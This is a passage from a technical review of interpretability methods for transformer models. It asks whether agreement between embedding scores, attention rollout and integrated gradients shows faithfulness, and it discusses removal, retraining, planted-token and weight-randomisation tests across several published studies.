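A study from July 2026 compared three rankings that differ by design. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. The training set had 12,744 people, and each measurement had its own token. They ranked the measurements by three scores:

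- PCA, applied to the measurements themselves, scored each one by its share in the main directions of variation.
- Attention rollout averaged each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, to represent the residual connection, and multiplied the layers together. A measurement's score was the total weight that flowed from it to all positions.
- A gradient explainer from the SHAP software computed Expected Gradients, the version of IG that averages over many real baselines.

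The average top-6 overlap between rollout and the gradient explainer ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the number of layers. The gradient explainer and PCA shared about two of their top six, and rollout and PCA shared few. Across all 72 measurements, the Spearman correlation was close to zero for every pair of methods.

Biccari and colleagues don't report the overlap expected by chance, but it is easy to calculate. Two random top-six lists from 72 measurements share 0.5 measurements on average, an overlap of 0.083. They share three or more only 0.6% of the time, so the overlap between rollout and the gradient explainer is well above chance. They share two or more 7.5% of the time, so the overlap with PCA is only weak evidence of agreement.

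The high overlap is largely compatible with the near-zero correlation, because two lists that share four of their top six and order everything else at random have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.15. Differences between training runs don't seem to explain the low correlations, since rollout rankings from different seeds had correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80 with one another, and the gradient explainer's were higher still. The two methods apparently pick out some of the same leading measurements and order the rest differently.

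Rollout leaves out the value vectors, so it describes where attention goes without showing what information is passed along. Its closest counterpart in embedding analysis is the selection score. The PCA part is even less informative about embedding analysis, because it describes variation in the input data and would be the same for an untrained model. The evidence is also limited to one group of people and three training runs per depth.

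Rollout and IG also agree only weakly on text models. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared explanations of DistilBERT's predictions for 500 texts from each of five datasets. The average Kendall correlation between IG and rollout ranged from 0.05 to 0.19, so the two methods ranked only 53% to 59% of token pairs in the same order. IG's correlation with Grad-SHAP, a method based on IG, was much higher, at 0.39 to 0.55. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention-based explanations by their rank correlation with other methods, because no existing method has proved good enough to serve as the standard.

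### The missing direct comparison

No study on arXiv appears to correlate an embedding score with aggregated integrated gradients across the same vocabulary, though published work comes close in several ways.

*GlobEnc* (2022) compared a score based on vector lengths with gradient saliency in fine-tuned BERT models. The average Spearman correlations on three datasets were between 0.72 and 0.78, far higher than rollout's agreement with IG. But the score uses vectors from inside the network, after attention has mixed in the context, so the same token can score differently in different inputs. The high correlations also depended on modelling the whole layer. A version that stopped after the layer's first normalisation had correlations between −0.21 and 0.08.

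Nelson (2026), in *Beyond Attention*, aggregated IG by token type. The model classifies stool samples as healthy or as showing inflammatory bowel disease, and has a token for each of 1,662 microbial species. Nelson compared each species' mean attribution with the attention it received from the classification token. Of the 15 species with the most attention, four were among the 15 that pushed predictions most strongly towards "healthy", and one was among the 15 that pushed most strongly towards disease. The two species with the most attention both had negative attributions, which support "healthy". Two random lists of 15 from about 1,600 species would share 0.14 species on average, but Nelson points out that IG tends to give abundant species larger scores, and the comparison doesn't control for abundance.

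An embedding comparison could go wrong with Nelson's baseline. Each token's vector is the sum of a species embedding and an abundance embedding. The baseline sets the abundance to zero but keeps the species embedding, so the species embedding gets an attribution of exactly zero. Correlating scores from the species table with these attributions would compare the species embeddings, which stay fixed, with the effect of changing the abundance embeddings.

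Oded and Shahar report both embedding distances and averaged attributions for INTERVenE, but distances between pairs of tokens don't give each token a single score to rank. BERT-LER may be a better candidate because Du and colleagues already have its embedding table and the attributions for every token in the test set. They would still need a class direction or fitted value scores, and would have to treat laboratory tests separately because each test's attribution combines the test's embedding with the embedding for its result.

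## What agreement and disagreement can establish

Suppose that Du and colleagues made this comparison for BERT-LER and found that value scores and aggregated attributions put many of the same codes at the top, far more than chance would. It would be natural to conclude that those codes matter to the model. Written out in full, the argument is

1. The two methods are independent.
2. Independent methods rarely make the same error.
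3. The two methods agree.
4. Therefore, the tokens that both rank highly matter to the model.

Researchers have made this argument about other methods. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trace it to Jain and Wallace (2019), who compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word. The idea was that two measures would be very unlikely to correlate unless both were faithful. Jain and Wallace found little correlation but acknowledged that the measures they compared attention with might not be faithful either. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, conclude that neither a correlation nor the lack of one is informative about faithfulness.

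Agreement between methods with separate sources of error would be some evidence that their shared result is correct. But value scores and integrated gradients are not very separate, and in one simple model they are the same calculation.

### Agreement that follows from algebra

Take a model that pays equal attention to every token. For a sequence of T tokens with embeddings e₁ to e_T and class direction v, the output is the average value score:

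F = (e₁ · v + … + e_T · v) / T

The gradient with respect to any token's embedding is v/T, whatever the other tokens are. It's the same at every point on the path, so IG from a zero baseline gives

attribution of token i = (e_i · v) / T

This is the token's value score divided by the sequence length, so the two methods must rank the tokens in a sequence identically. They would do so even if the embeddings were random numbers.

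Wu and colleagues' one-layer model starts out almost exactly like this. The methods therefore agree best before training, which can lower the agreement by giving some tokens more attention than others. In the four-word model, the Spearman correlation over all 16 two-word reviews is 0.8. Setting every selection score to zero raises it to 1, so a higher correlation is not always better evidence.

Both methods are right about the averaging model, since replacing a token's embedding with zeros changes the output by its value score divided by T. But once we have the number from one method, the number from the other adds no evidence.

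Averaging attributions across reviews can remove even this agreement. Suppose "great" appears only in reviews of 10 tokens and "superb" only in reviews of 40. Their mean attributions are 1/10 = 0.1 and 2/40 = 0.05. Although the value score of "great" is half as large, it ranks above "superb" solely because its reviews are shorter.

A different baseline can also create a disagreement. If the baseline puts the same vector b at every position, the attribution becomes

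(e_i · v − b · v) / T

Every token in the sequence shifts by the same amount, so the signed order stays the same. The order by size can change, as it does when the baseline is "great", with a value score of 1:

| Token type | Value score | Value score minus baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0 | −1 |
| great | 1 | 0 |
| awful | −1 | −2 |
| superb | 2 | 1 |

Ranked by absolute size, "superb" is first and "film" is last in the middle column. In the right-hand column, "awful" is first, "great" is last, and "film" ties with "superb". An analyst comparing absolute scores would report that the methods disagree, even though the scores differ only by a constant.

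### Shared causes in a real transformer

A 12-layer transformer doesn't average value scores, so integrated gradients can detect things that the embedding table can't show. But both methods use the same trained embeddings, and token frequency affects both.

Suppose that "the" occurs 5,100 times in positive reviews and 4,900 times in negative ones, while "superb" occurs 50 times, always in positive reviews. If each occurrence of "the" were a coin flip, an imbalance this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. But the signed frequency (positive count minus negative count) is 200 for "the" and 50 for "superb", so by Wu and colleagues' lemma, the first training step moves "the" four times as far along the class direction, apart from the error term. In a model close to the averaging one, both methods would rank "the" above "superb".

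Both methods are right that the model uses "the". But the model may be relying on a chance imbalance in its training data, and the agreement can't show whether it is. The frequency controls described earlier would at least show that the two lists agree partly because both follow token counts.

Agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence when they share fewer errors. Suppose that 5% of a vocabulary matters to the model, and that each method picks 60% of the tokens that matter and 10% of those that don't. A token picked by one method then has a 24% chance of mattering. If the methods pick independently, both among the tokens that matter and among those that don't, a token picked by both has a 65% chance. But if half of each method's false picks are tokens that both methods pick for the same reason, that chance falls to 26%, barely above the 24% for one method alone.

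### A theorem about perfect agreement

Even if a whole family of attribution methods agrees exactly, a basic question about the model can remain unanswered. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, including IG.

The theorem applies to any one feature of an input, a small interval around its current value, and any function g that describes how the output should depend on that feature inside the interval. For any number φ, there is a model that equals g inside the interval and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature an attribution of φ. The class of models has to be rich enough to contain functions with the necessary bends, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

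The single-feature case shows why this works and why the baseline matters. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the baseline lies outside the interval, g places no limit on f(x′), so a model whose slope can change between the interval and the baseline can have any attribution.

For example, let the input be 2, the baseline 0 and the interval 1.5 to 2.5. Two models both output 1 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so the feature has an attribution of 1 in each. The first model's output rises to 1.5 at the lower edge of the interval, then rises with a slope of 1. The second model's output rises to 2.5 at that edge, then falls with a slope of −1. A small increase in the feature therefore raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a test using only the attribution can do no better than random guessing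 at telling such models apart.

The theorem means that checking IG against another complete and linear method can't settle what a small change would do, because all such methods give the same φ for the same model. The theorem doesn't directly cover agreement between IG and a value score, because a value score isn't a complete attribution of an output.

The theorem is less damaging for tokens than it may sound, because a token can't change slightly, and the attribution in the example correctly gives the effect of returning the feature to its baseline. The theorem also shows only that such models exist, not that training tends to produce them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) points out that the proof relies on complicated functions with many linear pieces, and it proves a separate result for very simple functions. For these, scores for individual features fail as soon as one group of features is correlated,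 while scores for whole groups can succeed. This is a reason to score a phrase like "not great" as a unit.

### What a disagreement can mean

A disagreement between value scores and aggregated IG has at least five possible causes, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Other tokens change the token's effect, as "not" does to "great" | Keep the token, swap its neighbours and see whether its attribution changes |
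| Attention | The token has a strong value score but attracts little attention, like "superb" | Fit SLALOM's value and selection scores and rank by their product |
| Baseline | IG measures a difference from a reference, which a value score lacks | Repeat IG with a different kind of baseline |
| Rare tokens | The embedding has barely moved from its starting point | Retrain from other seeds and compare tokens by training count |
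| Badly chosen embedding score | A norm, a PCA axis or a misaligned class direction doesn't measure the effect on the class | Replace the score with IG on one-token sequences |

The embedding score and the baseline are worth checking first, because the analyst chooses both and can test them without retraining the model. Context and attention are harder to separate, because swapping a token's neighbours can change its attribution either through competition for attention or by altering the token's meaning. SLALOM models only the competition. If its formula, fitted on short sequences, also predicts the model's outputs on real ones, competition for attention is probably enough to explain the disagreement. Where the formula fails, the model is using combinations of tokens in ways the formula doesn't capture.

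Published studies that report disagreement often stop before this stage. In *A Transformers Analysis Pipeline (TrAP) to Evaluate LINE-1 RNA Sequence Content*, Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos (2026) trained a small BERT-like model to recognise RNA from LINE-1 elements, stretches of DNA that can copy themselves around the genome. The model reads RNA as overlapping fragments of 17 letters. For 900 reads, they computed IG from a padding baseline with 50 steps and compared it with the attention each fragment received in the last layer. The Spearman correlation between the two measures was 0.01 over all the LINE-1 fragments.

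Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos conclude that raw attention is not a reliable measure of importance. The correlation does show that attention can't replace IG in this model, but it can't show which of the two is wrong. They could disagree without either being wrong, because attention in the last layer goes to vectors that already mix information from many fragments, while IG scores the fragments at the input. Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos are more careful about biology, saying that only perturbation experiments could show whether the high-scoring fragments are functionally important.

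An embedding analysis of the same model would have a different problem, because many fragments share each row of the embedding table. The model assigns about 8.6 billion possible 17-letter fragments, counting each one and its reverse complement as the same, to 65,536 rows. Each row therefore represents about 131,000 possible fragments on average, most of them unrelated. If a value score from this table disagreed with IG on particular fragments, the shared rows would be an obvious possible cause.

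*Central Dogma Transformer* (Ota, 2026) describes a disagreement whose cause is easier to find. The model predicts how much a gene's activity changes when an experiment silences an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that regulates the gene. Its input covers 896 positions along the DNA. For each of 100 enhancer–gene pairs, Ota ranked these positions once by attention and once by the size of the gradient (plain gradients, not IG), then compared the top 20 from each ranking. On average, the two lists shared 2.2 positions.

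Two random lists would share 0.45 positions on average, so the methods agree about five times as often as chance but still pick mostly different positions. Attention is the likely cause of the disagreement. The model's queries come from fixed gene embeddings, and its attention patterns were almost the same for every gene, with correlations above 0.99. A ranking based on attention therefore hardly changes from gene to gene and can't reflect what is specific to one prediction.

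Ota looks for outside evidence in the enhancer-gene pair with the strongest effect, which involves the gene FNDC5. The largest gradient was at a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps fold DNA into loops, and separate laboratory data show that the enhancer and the gene touch each other. This fits the idea that the gradient found something real, but it doesn't favour the gradient over attention, because the attention peak was at another CTCF site and the contact data concern the enhancer and the gene, not either site. Changing the model's input at each site and rerunning the model would be a more direct test.

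Known chemistry cannot settle which method is faithful either. Fazel, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Protein Deep Learning Models*, applied nine attribution methods to protein models and checked whether the average scores of the 20 amino acids followed their chemical properties. For the model ProtBERT, IG scores rose with an amino acid's dipole moment, a measure of how its charge is spread, and the correlation was significant in three of four tests. Plain-gradient scores fell as the dipole moment rose in all four. Fazel and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may represent the property unstably or that the methods vary. Under either explanation, a method's scores could match the chemistry perfectly and still be unfaithful to the model, because the model may not use the dipole moment at all.

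### Removing tokens

The most direct outside check is to remove the top-ranked tokens and see whether the model's performance drops more than it does after removing random tokens. In text models, removing a token usually means replacing it with a mask. The problem, as with mask baselines, is that a fine-tuned model may never have seen heavily masked text. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found that normally fine-tuned RoBERTa models did worse on fully masked inputs than a rule that always guesses the most common class.

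One solution is to include masking in fine-tuning, as suggested earlier for BERTAgent. Half of each training batch stays intact, and each example in the other half is masked at a random rate between 0% and 100%. On 16 datasets, this didn't reduce ordinary performance, and in a statistical test the masked inputs were consistent with the training data in nearly all cases. The removal test then masks a share of the top-ranked tokens, recomputes the ranking on the remaining tokens, and repeats until every token is masked. Recomputing matters because when two tokens are redundant, one may become important only after the other is masked.

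The table shows the area, in per cent, between the performance curve for random masking and the curve for each ranking. A larger area means a more faithful ranking, and a negative area means the ranking did worse than random masking. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 consists of artificial reasoning questions.

| Ranking | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the most damaging order | 56.4 | 41.1 |
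| Effect of masking one token, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| IG, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| IG, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Integrated gradients passes the test on both datasets, and keeping the sign of its attributions helps a lot. On SST2, it does much worse than masking one token at a time, partly because the test also works by masking and so favors that method. On bAbI-2, there is no gap between the two methods, so the size of masking's advantage depends on the task.

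Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, apply both IG and input removal to a transformer that predicts the outcome of the next hearing in a criminal case. Their data cover 2,533 cases from one US city, with 20 possible outcomes such as a guilty plea or a bond decision. For each hearing, the model receives embeddings of the clerk's notes, the charges, earlier outcomes and the defendant's details. IG gave the clerk's notes an average score of 110.66, the current charges 41.97 and prior charges 18.77. Removing the notes lowered the model's micro-F1, a measure of accuracy, from 0.5715 to 0.5335, the largest drop for any single input they removed.

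Rosen and Culotta say that two methods independently identify the notes as the main source of information. The removal result is good evidence for that, but IG adds less than it seems to. Rosen and Culotta warn that raw IG scores depend on the number of coordinates, and the notes have 768 while the charges have 192. When the scores are divided by the number of coordinates, the charges score higher than the notes, 0.22 to 0.14. They also report standardised scores, but standardising across inputs within one outcome can't change the order of the inputs. IG's ranking of the charges in second place also has no outside support, because the removal tests didn't include the charges.

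The same experiment shows how redundancy can hide an important input. Removing the previous hearing's outcomes lowered micro-F1 by only 0.0026. With the notes already removed, removing those outcomes lowered it by a further 0.0239, about nine times as much. Someone who removed one input at a time would have concluded that the model hardly uses earlier outcomes.

The LINE-1 model's input is an extreme case of redundancy because nearly every letter belongs to many overlapping fragments. Masking one fragment therefore hides almost nothing, so a useful removal test would have to change the letters themselves.

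A removal test could also check the argument from agreement directly. The analyst would take token types with similar attributions and frequencies, and split them by whether the embedding score also ranks them highly. Removing each group from held-out sequences would show whether the types that both methods rank highly have a larger effect. If they don't, the embedding score has added nothing to IG.

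### Retraining without the tokens

An older way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar masked inputs is to mask the top-ranked tokens throughout the dataset and train a new model on what remains. If accuracy falls more than it does after random masking, the top-ranked tokens contained useful information. Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for images in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain").

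Redundancy is also a problem here. In a review that reads "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", which the retrained model can use instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues therefore recomputed the ranking after each round of masking and retraining. They tested a recurrent network (an LSTM) and RoBERTa on eight datasets. A score of 100 meant that masking in ranked order removed all useful information at once, and 0 meant that the ranking was no better than random.

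| Dataset | IG on the recurrent network | IG on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (reasoning questions) | 25.9 | −27.9 |

IG worked on film reviews in both networks. On SNLI and bAbI-3, it worked in one network and did worse than random in the other. Validating IG on one model therefore does not show that it works on another, and the same caution applies to agreement between IG and an embedding score.

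Unlike removal, retraining shows whether the tokens carry information that a new model can't find elsewhere. The original model may have used different tokens. The masks can also reveal the label. If the ranking leads the analyst to mask "bad" in negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive.

Masking a single token type everywhere only renames it. If every "bad" is masked, for example, the retrained model can learn that the mask means "bad". To test whole token types, the analyst should instead delete the tokens, or mask many types at once from both ends of the ranking.

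### Planting a token

All these tests lack a known right answer. Bastings and colleagues supplied one by planting artificial shortcuts in real datasets and checking whether attribution methods found them. Madsen, Meade and colleagues report that Bastings and colleagues also concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. They consider this test the most valid of the earlier ones, but point out that a model may behave very differently on examples with a planted shortcut than on ordinary ones.

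To test value scores and IG this way, an analyst could add a made-up word to the vocabulary, put it only in positive reviews and train the model. Removing the word should then sharply lower the model's confidence in the positive label, which would confirm that the model uses it. Both methods should rank the word near the top. But this is the easiest case for an embedding score, because the word has the same meaning in every context.

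A harder version uses two planted words, A and B, and a review is positive only when it contains exactly one of them. Suppose reviews containing neither word, only A, only B, or both are equally common. A then occurs equally often under each label, so its signed frequency is zero, and Wu and colleagues' lemma predicts no movement along the class direction in the first step.

IG does better. Suppose that the trained model computes

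F = a + b − 2ab

where a and b are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. With both at 0 in the baseline, A gets an attribution of 1 when it appears alone and 0 when it appears with B, so its mean is 0.5. Removing A always changes the output by 1. The value score could therefore miss a word that decides the label, and IG would find it but understate its effect. Here we know the cause of the disagreement and which method is closer to the truth.

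### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a control that doesn't require removing inputs, which led to the dispute over IG and handwritten digits. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the explanation changed. If the explanation stayed the same, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

*Probing, Attribution, and Attention in a Siamese Mouse-Dynamics Biometric Encoder* (Gahr, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, pairs its findings with controls of this kind. Its model uses mouse movements to check whether a bank customer is the real account holder. The model is a recurrent network with two attention layers, not a pure transformer. It reads up to 100 mouse events, each described by seven numbers, and measures how far the session is from the customer's earlier ones.

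Several findings looked different after the controls. IG clearly ranked the seven input features, but it ranked the same feature first in untrained networks of the same shape. The ranking mainly followed the units of measurement, since the features' standard deviations range from 0.2 for event type to 360,000 for the time between events in milliseconds. Gahr drew no conclusion about which feature matters most. An embedding's length can distort unsigned token scores in the same way.

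In another result, two methods agreed on a pattern that came from the network's design and that training had weakened. IG gave more weight to events late in a session. A method without gradients, which replaced one event at a time and measured the change in distance, gave a similar profile, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Both methods were right, because late events do affect this model's output more. But late events had even more influence in the untrained networks. On a scale from 0 for the start of a session to 1 for the end, the influence of total mouse movement had an average position of 0.83 in the untrained networks and 0.58 in the trained one.

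Gahr also compared IG with attention and found a rank correlation of 0.34 between the first layer's attention weights and the IG scores. Removing the top-ranked events changed the distance more than removing random events did, by 0.178 for IG but only 0.033 for the best part of the attention mechanism. The test removed events by replacing them with the same median event that served as the IG baseline, so it probably favoured IG somewhat. Even so, attention was much less useful for finding the events that affect the decision than its moderate correlation with IG would suggest.

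The same control would work for value scores and aggregated IG. The analyst would compute their correlation in the trained model and in several untrained networks of the same shape. If the correlation were similar in the untrained networks, the agreement would reflect the design of the model or the analysis. In Wu and colleagues' one-layer model, the untrained correlation would be close to 1 for sequences of equal length, so even a correlation of 0.8 after training wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned to use the top-ranked tokens.
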